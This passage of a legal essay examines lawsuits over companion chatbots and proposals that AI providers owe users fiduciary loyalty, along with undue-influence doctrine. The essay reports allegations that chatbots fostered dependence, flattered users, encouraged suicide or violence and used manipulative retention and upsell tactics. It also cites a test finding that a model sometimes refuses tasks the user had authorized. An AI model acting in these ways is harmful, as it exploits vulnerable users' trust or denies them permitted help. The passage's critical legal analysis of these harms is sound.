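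In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so Conway never had to return to the subject. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the rulings on duty, design or speech.

### Dependence in the suits against OpenAI

Much of the litigation now concerns ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the April 2025 suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and that it later encouraged him to harm himself, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Their complaint quotes a message in which ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was "still your friend".

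Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused their 23-year-old son's mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Their complaint is that an update made an assistant dangerous, whereas Ana complains that an update took away the companion she knew.

Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated Raine, Shamblin and ten other suits on February 3, 2026, over the Raines' opposition, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He also paused all twelve until a new judge took over, which delayed any ruling on whether the claims were legally sound. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against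 OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None of these suits appears to have produced a verdict or a ruling on duty.

In their request for coordination, lawyers for several of the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's products "were designed to and did foster harmful psychological dependency". They listed the features they held responsible:

- a memory that stores intimate personal details
- mannerisms that convey human-like empathy
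- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter users and affirm what they feel
- insistence on continuing the conversation
- round-the-clock availability that can displace human relationships

The list closely matches the ethical argument's premise, that providers invite dependence. But the British trial supports the claim about empathy better than the claim about memory, and a jury may hesitate to call constant availability a defect.

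The lawyers cited users' dependence as evidence that the product was dangerous. Their opening summary of the claims covers unsafe design, inadequate testing and a failure to warn. It doesn't mention a special relationship, a breach of fiduciary duty or undue influence. When they described a user's "relationship" with a chatbot, they put the word in quotation marks.

There are practical reasons for this choice. The two firms that led the request specialize in applying product liability to technology companies. Coordination also requires the suits to have a lot in common, and the plaintiffs all used the same product but had different relationships with it. A claim based on a special relationship would probably face the objection about custody that Garcia's lawyers couldn't answer. Nobody seems to have pressed such claims very hard, so their omission is weak evidence that they would fail.

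One newer suit combines two complaints that negligence law treats differently. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to Mathias and romanticized death, which would count as creating a risk. He also alleges that ChatGPT didn't end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, which looks more like a failure to rescue. If the judge follows Conway and treats releasing the product as the source of the duty, the difference may not matter much. Even then, it is doubtful that ending the conversation would have been the careful response.

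Google faces a similar suit over its own chatbot, Gemini. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, sued the company over his son's suicide. He alleges that his son had come to believe Gemini was his conscious AI wife. If so, Gavalas was in a different position from Ana, and his father can argue that Google allowed him to develop a false belief as well as a dependence.

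### Victims who never used the chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate's suit against OpenAI is one of the coordinated cases. The estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to depend on it emotionally while portraying the people around him as enemies.

Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause that suit because of the state case. He refused on April 13, 2026, finding that the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling concerns which court should hear the dispute and doesn't address duty.

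If duty depended on relationship, the two estates would need different arguments. Soelberg's estate could point to his long conversations with ChatGPT. Adams had no such relationship, so a duty to protect her would have to come from OpenAI's relationship with Soelberg, her son, as the therapists' duty to Tatiana Tarasoff came from their relationship with their patient. A duty based on releasing a risky product would cover both more easily.

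In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

This is a strong answer if the complaint is that OpenAI stayed silent, because alarms can be false and no professional standard exists for judging which users are dangerous.

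The lack of a duty to warn is a weaker answer to the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. A driver who hits someone can't avoid liability by saying he had no duty to warn them. The suit is in Florida, where *McCain* imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others. The federal judge there doesn't have to follow Conway, but does have to apply the same state law. The plaintiff would still have to show that violence by a user was foreseeable and that ChatGPT's replies contributed to it.

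A more recent suit alleges even more active involvement. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the allegation that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then drew up a plan to help her murder him. A court that accepted those facts would have little reason to discuss duties to warn.

### The states' suits

State attorneys general have sued under consumer protection law, which mostly avoids the question of duty. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed against OpenAI in their own states' courts on October 14, 2026. The eight states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026.

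The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The attorneys general treat the perceived relationship as evidence of motive, arguing that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and build dependency.

A state suing over deception generally has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that the company owed a particular user a duty or caused a particular death. This makes the suits easier to win in some respects, but they depend on what OpenAI told the public. A provider that made no claims about safety and openly cultivated dependence would face less risk from such suits.

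The theory could protect Ana in a way that Garcia's deception claim couldn't. She knows her companion is software, but not how the provider tuned it or what the provider's tests showed. If the provider advertised the chatbot as safe for lonely people while its own tests suggested otherwise, it would have misled her about something she couldn't check.

### Section 230, misuse and causation

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a person libeled in a Facebook post usually can't sue Facebook. The law seems ill-suited to chatbots, because the model generates the reply and the provider built or chose the model. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the law wouldn't protect content generated by AI.

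A provider has a better argument under Section 230 when users design the characters. On Character.AI, a user can write a character's name and description and share the character with others, so the provider could argue that another user supplied the harmful material. But Garcia alleged that custom characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data. Conway's order doesn't discuss Section 230.

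The defense is also in tension with the free-speech one. If a company calls the chatbot's words its own expression, it is harder for the company to argue that somebody else provided them. Goldman points out that Character Technologies avoided having to say whether it was publishing the words, because it argued for users' right to *receive* them.

OpenAI raised misuse as a defense against the Raines in November 2025, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to behave.

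The law generally expects companies to plan for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI's figures on suicidal users show that it could foresee this kind, regardless of its terms of use. The repeated referrals are a more serious point because they suggest that OpenAI had taken some precautions, though a jury might ask why those conversations continued as far as they did.

Causation may be the hardest thing to prove in many of these cases. OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT. Sewell had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, and his parents had recently taken away his phone. A chatbot could still have made a difference, since people who are already vulnerable may be the ones it affects most. But a jury would have to judge that partly from chat logs, which cover only some of a person's life.

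A claim about a missing warning also depends on whether someone could have seen the warning and acted on it. Garcia says she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had been warned, but Goldman asks whether a parent who didn't use the app would have seen a warning. In Florida, users can't base a claim on the lack of a warning about a danger they already knew about. Ana didn't need a warning that she was talking to software, but a provider could still have warned her that she might come to depend on it.

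## Whether providers should owe loyalty as fiduciaries

The provider could have warned Ana that she might come to depend on her companion, but a warning wouldn't have stopped it from exploiting that dependence. A duty of care might not have either, as long as nobody got hurt. The law firm ZwillGen points out that a provider can offer an AI product that is safe and works as intended, and still put profit ahead of the person using it. Fiduciary duty addresses that problem directly because it requires loyalty as well as competence.

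### What loyalty adds to care

A fiduciary holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person, the beneficiary. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance and a lawyer who runs a client's case are both fiduciaries. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in a 1928 ruling that a trustee must meet a standard "stricter than the morals of the market place", a phrase the privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes in a post for TeachPrivacy.

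A fiduciary can't use her position to do business with herself. A trustee may not sell her own car to the trust, even at a fair price, unless a court or the beneficiaries approve. A fiduciary must also disclose any interest that conflicts with the beneficiary's, and she must keep the beneficiary's secrets and not profit from them.

The remedies also differ, because a negligence claim compensates the claimant for a loss, whereas a claim for disloyalty can take away the fiduciary's gain (disgorgement) even if the beneficiary lost nothing. In the English case *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), a family trust's solicitor used information from his work for the trust to buy shares in a company the trust partly owned. Although the trust also made money from the deal, the House of Lords made him hand over his profit, minus generous pay for his work, because he had not obtained properly informed consent.

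Disgorgement matters for Ana because many things a provider might do with her trust would cause her very little loss. Suppose the provider earned $5 by telling an advertiser that she is a lonely widow. Her loss would be hard to put a figure on, and negligence law would probably give her nothing. Disgorgement would take the $5 from the provider, or $5 million if it had done the same to a million users.

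### How someone becomes a fiduciary

A person can become a fiduciary by taking on a recognized role, such as trustee or lawyer, or by accepting another person's trust in a relationship that a court later decides created fiduciary duties. Providing a companion chatbot is not a recognized fiduciary role, so unless a legislature makes it one, Ana would have to rely on the facts of her relationship with the provider.

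The toy retailer eToys sued Goldman Sachs, the bank that had sold its shares to the public, and based its fiduciary claim on the facts of their relationship. The two companies had an ordinary commercial contract, but eToys alleged that the bank had also advised it on the share price while secretly standing to gain if the price was too low. New York's highest court let the claim go ahead in 2005. Tuch, who discusses the case in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, notes that courts consider several factors in such cases and that no single one is decisive.

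A fiduciary must have power over a dependent person and must also have made an undertaking, an express or implied commitment to act in that person's interest, on which the person reasonably relies. Power alone is not enough. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that employers have a great deal of discretion over their employees' lives without being their fiduciaries. Lange argues that companies make an undertaking through design when they build an assistant that expresses constancy and concern for the user and invites her to rely on it.

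That step is the most doubtful. A bartender who remembers a regular's troubles and asks about them, hoping she will come back, hasn't promised to put her interests ahead of the bar's. Courts don't usually treat ordinary friends as fiduciaries either, although the legal scholar Ethan Leib has argued that they sometimes should. Ana's lawyers would do better to search her 850 hours of conversation for a statement closer to a promise. If the companion told her that it only wanted what was best for her, that is close to an express commitment, and the provider could have prevented it.

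### The argument over information fiduciaries

Scholars first argued that providers owe users loyalty as fiduciaries when writing about companies that collect personal data. The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some online service providers already qualified as fiduciaries, and Solove made a similar proposal in 2004. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School named the idea and did the most to make it influential. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), he presented it as a way to protect privacy without violating the First Amendment. In 2016, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard brought it to a wider audience in *The Atlantic*.

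*Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) adopts Balkin's definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that has taken on special duties about the information it obtains through a relationship. Doctors and lawyers are the models. Like a patient, a Facebook user reveals a lot of information to someone who knows far more than she does about what will happen to it. In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill that would have put such duties on online services.

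*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) is the best-known attack on the idea. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School agreed that the law should intervene against dominant platforms but doubted that it should do so through fiduciary duties. Facebook's directors already owed loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. For example, addictive use harms many users but increases revenue.

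In *Symposium*, their introduction to an online debate about the article, Khan and Pozen also questioned the comparison with doctors. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook doesn't need to track people around the internet to let them talk to their friends. It has chosen to require that data in exchange for its service. Patients also understand the basic terms of their treatment, while surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it was classifying their interests and traits.

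Some defenders replied that critics were asking too much of the analogy. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* conceded that no court had yet recognized an information fiduciary, and argued that the idea was valuable mainly as a framework for writing privacy laws. Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, restated the case in terms of dependence, arguing that people are increasingly vulnerable to companies that use their data to predict and control what they do.

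Several of Khan and Pozen's points apply less strongly to companion providers. Ana pays for her chatbot, whereas advertisers were Facebook's only paying customers. A companion also needs sensitive information to do its job, as a doctor does. It can't comfort a widow without knowing that her husband has died. Consent is still a problem because Ana doesn't know what the provider trained the chatbot to achieve or what happens to the record of what she tells it.

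### What companions have that platforms lacked

The proposal never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks thinks it failed because digital platforms lack three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation from the user, and vulnerability based on trust. Companies now market AI systems as advisors, therapists, agents and companions, and Marks argues that these systems cultivate all three.

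Under Marks's approach, a court would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how users actually relied on it. The system's presentation of itself is a new factor because a chatbot, unlike a trustee's usual tools, can create the fiduciary relationship through what it tells the user. The deployer, meaning the company that offers the chatbot to users, would then owe them duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. The duty of loyalty would specifically bar exploiting their emotional reliance.

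The required trust and vulnerability are easy to show in Ana's case, but it is less clear what she has delegated to the provider. A client delegates decisions about her case to her lawyer, while Ana hasn't asked the provider to decide anything for her. Ana's lawyers could argue that she has left the provider in control of something important to her, as a patient does with a therapist, who mostly doesn't make decisions for the patient either. A court might accept that, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of delegation.

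Marks doesn't claim that every chatbot creates these duties. Systems fall on a spectrum according to how they present themselves. At one end are those that companies deliberately market for traditional fiduciary roles, and at the other are those to which users attribute an authority the systems never claimed. A chatbot sold as a therapist is near the first end. Leo, the boyfriend Ayrin created with ordinary ChatGPT, is probably closer to the second, though less so once ChatGPT began to play the part.

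Ana's companion is hard to classify because friendship isn't a traditional fiduciary role. Its provider has made strong claims about caring but perhaps none about expertise. If courts looked only at whether a chatbot claimed to be a professional, a provider could avoid fiduciary duties by selling affection and never mentioning therapy. Marks's attention to emotional reliance suggests a better reading, in which a provider that presents its chatbot as devoted to the user owes her loyalty, even if it doesn't owe her medical skill.

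Marks also argues that companies shouldn't be able to disclaim these duties in standard terms of service. Loyal Agents, a Stanford project on AI agents, found a clause in OpenAI's agreement with business customers stating that the parties are independent contractors and not each other's agents. That agreement doesn't cover consumers, but a companion provider could easily include a similar clause in its own terms. It could then use a document Ana has probably never read to disclaim responsibility for the trust it invites in every conversation.

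Fiduciary law normally lets people waive some protections. Tuch notes that a lawyer's client can accept most conflicts of interest by giving informed consent. The two positions are compatible if consent has to concern a particular conflict that the provider has explained. Ana could then agree to let the provider use her conversations to improve its crisis replies, but clicking "I agree" before her first conversation wouldn't waive its duty of loyalty altogether.

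### Different duties or more of the same

Several other proposals would require providers to be loyal, but they disagree about where the duty comes from and what it includes.

| Proposal | What creates the duty | What the provider would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | Marketing, design, self-presentation and actual reliance | Loyalty, care, confidentiality |
| Lange | A commitment made through design, on which users rely | Loyalty, care, good faith, candor |
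| Erickson | Humanlike design that suggests understanding or competence | Action in the user's best interest, handling of conflicts, privacy |
| Frei and Sparzynski | A new legal requirement | Safety, emergency response, prevention of harmful dependence |

Lange is the most explicit about companions. In Lange's view, all four duties apply once a deployment meets the threshold for fiduciary status. What the duties require depends on the system's purpose, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long the company means them to keep using it. A companion's provider therefore has the same duties as the maker of a productivity assistant, but owes more care and candor. Lange thinks a general assistant used for months with personal context will ordinarily meet the threshold too.

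Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, also applies one standard to many kinds of conversational systems, but concentrates on those that act like advisors. Under this standard, a company could still try to keep users engaged, as long as it put their interests first. Erickson would also have the chatbot disclose conflicts of interest during the conversation. For instance, if someone asked Grok about Elon Musk, it could remind the user who owns it. This might be an effective safeguard for companions, since a sales pitch would be less persuasive if the chatbot said, "I should tell you that my company earns money if you buy this."

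In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) come closest to asking for a duty specific to companion chatbots. They argue that telling people a chatbot is artificial can backfire, because some users, especially socially anxious ones, may then trust it more and tell it more. Following the law professor Gaia Bernstein, they suggest a "duty of loyalty" that would require providers to keep users safe, respond to emergencies and prevent harmful dependence.

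Most of this overlaps with the duty of care. However, a provider could detect every emergency and still sell what users had told it to an advertiser. Preventing dependence would also add substantially to what fiduciaries normally owe, because a lawyer doesn't usually have to ask whether a client should keep coming back. Lange would address dependence through the duty of care, which requires companies to look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice. The practical difference is whether a provider must act against dependence itself or only when there are signs that it is harmful. The second version is better for Ana, who may have good reasons to spend her evenings this way.

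Erickson and Lange also disagree about what it means to act in someone's interest. Erickson wants chatbots to consider the user's health and well-being more fully than present safety rules do, while still respecting the user's choices. Lange worries about companies that act on their own idea of what is good for users. A trustee who invests competently but lets her ideology determine her investments has breached good faith, even if the investments do well. In Lange's view, a company does something similar if it makes an established assistant resist its users more because it thinks that is better for them, so loyalty in this sense limits well-meant decisions as well as self-interested ones.

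### What Ana's provider would have to change

Suppose Ana's provider judges each version of its chatbot partly by how many minutes people spend talking to it. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measurement. Loyalty requires optimizing for signs that users benefit. User satisfaction is an imperfect guide, and relying on it is mainly a question of competence, unless the company knows it is misleading and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. Engagement targets, such as minutes of conversation, create a conflict of interest when the company uses them to retain users or earn money from them.

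On this view, the conflict of interest is a breach even if Ana never gets worse. Negligence law would do little about the hint that kept departing users talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, because a lost minute isn't an injury. But a provider that owed users loyalty couldn't keep the hint just because it lengthened conversations.

The provider also could not prove its loyalty by showing that the chatbot's answers look good. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests AI agents on 47 scenarios and finds that a model sometimes refuses tasks the user had authorized. Such tests are useful, but Lange argues that correcting the answers leaves the company with the same incentive when it designs the next version. Lange therefore wants companies to separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the chatbot treats people, keep records of the reasons for those decisions,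 and let independent reviewers examine them.

The lifetime plan is a clearer case. Charging a fee isn't disloyal in itself, since lawyers and doctors charge fees too, and Ana agreed to pay $20 a month before she had any bond with the chatbot. But the provider made the $300 offer through the companion, after she had begun to trust it. American lawyers who do business with their clients generally have to offer fair terms, explain them in writing and advise the client to consult someone independent. A chatbot provider might do the equivalent by making the offer outside the conversation, on an ordinary day, and stating plainly that the plan saves money only after 15 months and that the provider doesn't promise to keep the companion running that long.

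If the provider had deliberately timed the offer for a bad evening, it would have used Ana's confidences to sell her something. The duty of loyalty forbids that, and the duty of candor would at least require the provider to tell her why the offer had appeared. A court could order it to give up the profit from every plan it had sold this way, including plans bought by people who were happy with them. The law of undue influence would determine whether Ana could also cancel her purchase.

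A duty of loyalty would probably have its largest effect on how the provider handles Ana's data. Browning (2026) notes in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that companions are designed to ask users personal questions rather than wait for them to volunteer information. After 14 months, the provider may know more about Ana's grief than her doctor does. Lange's earlier paper on the power to rewrite relationships cites Character.AI's terms, which claim perpetual and irrevocable rights over what users write, even after they delete their accounts.

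*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief on AI agents that carry out tasks for people, proposes a stricter rule. Companies could use information from these interactions only to do what the user asked, and would need informed consent to use it for advertising, model training or sale. The brief compares a company that breaks this rule to a lawyer who trades shares on information from a client, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client is unharmed. The proposal covers only agents that act with a user's delegated authority, so it wouldn't clearly protect Ana, but the reasoning applies at least as well to someone who reveals her grief to a chatbot as to someone who uses an agent to book a hotel.

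Advertising is hard to reconcile with loyalty even if no data leaves the company. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) argues against normalizing advertising in companion apps, because these conversations create expectations of intimacy and trust. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, adds in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that advertising makes a chatbot's ability to shift people's beliefs and preferences economically valuable. An advertisement for a cruise that appears after Ana mentions her empty weekends may be harmless, but if the companion recommends the cruise as a friend would, the cruise line is paying the provider to use her trust.

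Training is less clear-cut, because the provider could use conversations like Ana's to teach its chatbot to respond better to bereaved people, which she might well support, or to learn which replies persuade widows to renew their subscriptions. Asking permission for "training" in general would hide this difference, so candor would require the provider to say what the training is for.

Other companies might also be liable. Solove points to *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), in which a court held that an insurer could be liable for inducing a doctor to betray a patient's confidence. If the provider owed Ana confidentiality, an advertiser that knowingly persuaded the provider to share her disclosures could face a similar claim.

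However, loyalty doesn't always mean looking at less data. Lange's duty of care obliges a provider to monitor for harm that users can't see in themselves, and Lange acknowledges that this monitoring gives the provider more power over users. To protect privacy, a provider may choose a system that prevents it from reading conversations, but it may not do so to avoid learning about harm. In Ana's case, the provider should be able to use her messages to notice that she is in danger, but not to decide when to sell her something. Audit records would matter because the same software could do both.

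### Whether a company can be loyal

Khan and Pozen's objection about shareholders applies to most companion providers, since loyalty would cost them money. Tuch replies that the objection mixes up the corporation and its directors. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, while the information-fiduciary proposal would make the corporation owe duties to users. Directors must keep the corporation within the law, and those who knowingly let it break its obligations can be liable even if the breach was profitable. Goldman Sachs already manages more than $1 trillion as a fiduciary for its customers, and Tuch finds no court that has seen a conflict between that role and its directors' duties.

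Tuch's answer seems right about the law, but it works best when the duty to users is clear. Directors can obey a ban on selling conversations to advertisers, while a duty to serve users' "best interests" lets them choose whichever reading costs the company least. Tuch accepts that supporters of the fiduciary model need to say more specifically what it would require.

A provider with millions of users can't give all of them what they want. A less affectionate chatbot might hurt Ana but help a user who is neglecting his friends. Lange leaves such conflicts for later work, while *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) holds that a system with many beneficiaries has to combine their interests. Trust law has dealt with a smaller version of this problem for centuries by requiring trustees to treat multiple beneficiaries impartially. Letting users adjust the chatbot's settings would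 also reduce these conflicts. In any case, the main demands of loyalty concern conflicts between the provider and its users, and Ana loses nothing if the provider also stops exploiting other users on their bad evenings.

Whether a company that earns money from use can be loyal at all depends partly on its business model. If Ana pays $20 a month and talks for h hours, and each hour costs the provider c dollars in computing, the provider keeps 20 − ch dollars. An extra hour reduces its profit unless it makes her more likely to renew. If the chatbot were free and earned a dollars an hour from advertising, the provider would keep (a − c)h dollars, and every extra hour would be profitable as long as a was greater than c. So a subscription doesn't remove the conflict, but it gives the provider less reason than advertising does to prolong each conversation.

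Professionals face similar temptations. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more from a longer case, and the law punishes unnecessary work but still allows hourly fees. Lange thinks chatbots are a harder case because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while a company may train its chatbot's replies for engagement. Fiduciary law requires fiduciaries to eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, and otherwise to keep it from affecting their judgment. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity.

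A provider wouldn't have to close its app. It could stop using retention to train or select its models and still charge for the service. Flourish, the wellness companion in the audit of how apps respond to goodbyes, already avoids the most obvious retention tactics. Khan and Pozen thought loyalty implausible mainly for businesses built on behaviorally targeted advertising, and that objection wouldn't rule out a plain subscription.

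It may be unclear which company owes the user loyalty. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that an AI agent's behavior depends on everyone from the firm that trained the model to the developer who built the app, and that the user has no contract with most of them. Marks would hold the deployer responsible, while Lange would assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. Lange's approach better suits a companion built on another firm's model. Ana's provider decides when to offer her a plan, but the model's tendency to flatter people may come from the firm that trained it.

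Courts might also refuse to extend the law this far without legislation. Marks thinks they can start now, because they have long recognized new fiduciary relationships based on the facts of a case. Genasci Smith and colleagues think legislation is necessary, because agency law requires the user to directly control the agent's actions. That requirement is specific to agency, so it doesn't rule out a claim based on trust that a company invited and accepted. But a court would have to treat affection as an undertaking, and lawyers in the main ChatGPT cases haven't made that argument central to their claims.

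Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label would make people complacent and distract from reforms that reduce companies' power. Tuch answers that strict enough duties might themselves force companies to change their business models. Lange presents fiduciary duties as an addition to regulation and competition policy, but admits that companies might adopt the recommended procedures without addressing the underlying conflict.

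The danger may be greater with companions, because trust is part of the product. A provider could advertise that the law requires its chatbot to put users first, which would give lonely people another reason to confide in it. But Genasci Smith and colleagues note that disloyal steering is invisible to users and usually does each of them little harm, so private lawsuits alone wouldn't stop it. A legislature could make the fiduciary label harder to abuse by giving regulators access to providers' records and listing the main prohibitions, such as a ban on advertising based on what users confide. The broader duty of loyalty would then cover tactics the legislature hadn't foreseen.

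## Undue influence and consent given inside a companion relationship

Ana may be able to cancel her $300 lifetime plan even if no court ever treats her provider as a fiduciary. Courts can undo a contract or gift obtained through undue influence, meaning persuasion that takes unfair advantage of trust or dominance. Judges developed the rules in disputes over nuns, wives and widows, and no court appears to have applied them to a chatbot. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) doesn't list undue influence among the common claims in chatbot suits. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023), which discusses chatbots, mentions it as an example of the extra protection courts give vulnerable people, such as those who change their wills late in life.

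### Actual and presumed influence

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. The wives said they had signed under their husbands' influence. Lord Nicholls explained that judges look at how a person came to agree, and won't treat her consent as a free choice if someone obtained it by unacceptable means, even if she understood the deal.

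A claimant can prove *actual* undue influence by showing what the other party did, such as threatening her. If she has no such evidence, she can rely on *presumed* undue influence by proving two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it.

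The other party must then produce evidence that she decided freely, and will normally lose if it has none.

English courts assume influence in a few relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, and don't let anyone dispute it. They don't assume it in marriage, because spouses often make each other large gifts out of affection. They don't assume it for companion chatbots either, so Ana would have to prove that she trusted her companion. Her 850 hours of conversation are good evidence, although she has trusted it with her grief, and Lord Nicholls's main example was trusting someone to manage one's money. He added that no single test covers every case, and that dependence and vulnerability can also be enough.

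The requirement that the transaction call for an explanation comes from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave her superior, Miss Skinner, almost all her property. Lord Justice Lindley reasoned that if a gift to a trusted person is small, the giver must show that the recipient actually used their influence. If the gift is too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient must justify it. The House of Lords kept this requirement because it would be absurd to presume that every child's Christmas present to a parent came from undue influence.

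The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the claimant had independent advice. Miss Allcard had none, and the sisterhood's rules forbade her to consult outsiders without permission. Advice isn't always enough, because a person can understand what she is giving away and still be unable to refuse. Judges therefore ask whether the advice freed her to decide. Ana can't reasonably be expected to hire a lawyer over $300, but a provider could ask her to wait a day and talk to a friend. Her companion's opinion of the plan wouldn't count as independent advice, because the provider is using the companion to sell it.

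American courts often use section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming the persuader won't act against her welfare. According to LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller*, Maine's highest court adopted this definition in a case about a woman with a history of psychiatric illness who sold her land far too cheaply.

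Ana fits the second description better, but the word "justifies" is a problem for her because she knows that a company runs her companion, and adults generally expect companies to look after their own interests. Her lawyers could reply that the provider built a character who tells her it would miss her. It would be odd for the provider to design the character to win her trust and then argue that her trust was unreasonable.

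### Pressure on someone in distress

A claimant doesn't always need a relationship of trust to claim undue influence. In June 1964, police in California arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi, on charges of homosexual activity that a court later dismissed. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when his principal and the school superintendent came to his apartment. He signed a resignation after they told him, by his account, that they had his best interests at heart, that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest if he didn't resign immediately.

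In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal found no special trust between Odorizzi and his employer but still let him try to undo his resignation. The court held that undue influence can consist of excessive pressure on a weakened person, and that the weakness can be as temporary as exhaustion or emotional anguish. It also listed seven common signs of such pressure.

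| Sign | Odorizzi's resignation | Ana's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | The day after his arrest | An evening when she was feeling bad |
| Unusual place | His apartment | In a private conversation, though apps often sell upgrades this way |
| Demand to finish at once | Yes | Only if the offer was about to expire |
| Stress on the dangers of delay | Dismissal and publicity | Only if the companion warned her about losing it |
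| Several persuaders | Two officials | One companion |
| No outside adviser | None | None |
| Claim that there is no time for advice | Yes | Nothing suggests this |

A court can find the pressure excessive when several of these signs occur together. Ana can show that the timing was bad and that she had no adviser, but so could most people who shop online at night. The judges in *Odorizzi* warned against helping buyers who merely have second thoughts. A woman who buys an unfashionable dress on impulse can't return it just because the saleswoman used "all her wiles".

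An older case the judges discussed, *Moore v. Moore*, is more favorable to Ana. Four of a dead man's relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to sign over her share of his estate within two days of his burial. The court reasoned that the business could easily have waited, and that the relatives could explain any innocent reason for the timing. They hadn't, so the court inferred that they had chosen that moment because she was weak. Ana's provider might easily explain its timing if, for example, every customer received the same offer that week. It would struggle to do so if its records showed that low mood triggered the offer.

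### Ana's plan under California's four factors

California adopted a more detailed definition of undue influence in 2013 to protect older people from financial abuse. Section 15610.70, in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, defines it as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will "and results in inequity". Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result.

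The elder-abuse law probably doesn't cover Ana, who is 58, because it protects people aged 65 and over and younger adults whose disabilities limit them. Quinn and Heisler (2019) point out in *Undue Influence* that contract disputes in California still use a definition of undue influence from 1872. But the four factors are a good way to see where her case is strong.

*Vulnerability* is Ana's best point. The statute mentions emotional distress, isolation and dependency, and she was distressed and had come to depend on the companion. Courts also consider whether the influencer knew or should have known about the vulnerability. If Ana told her companion how bad the evening was, the provider's system had that information before it made the offer. The provider has a better defense if she didn't.

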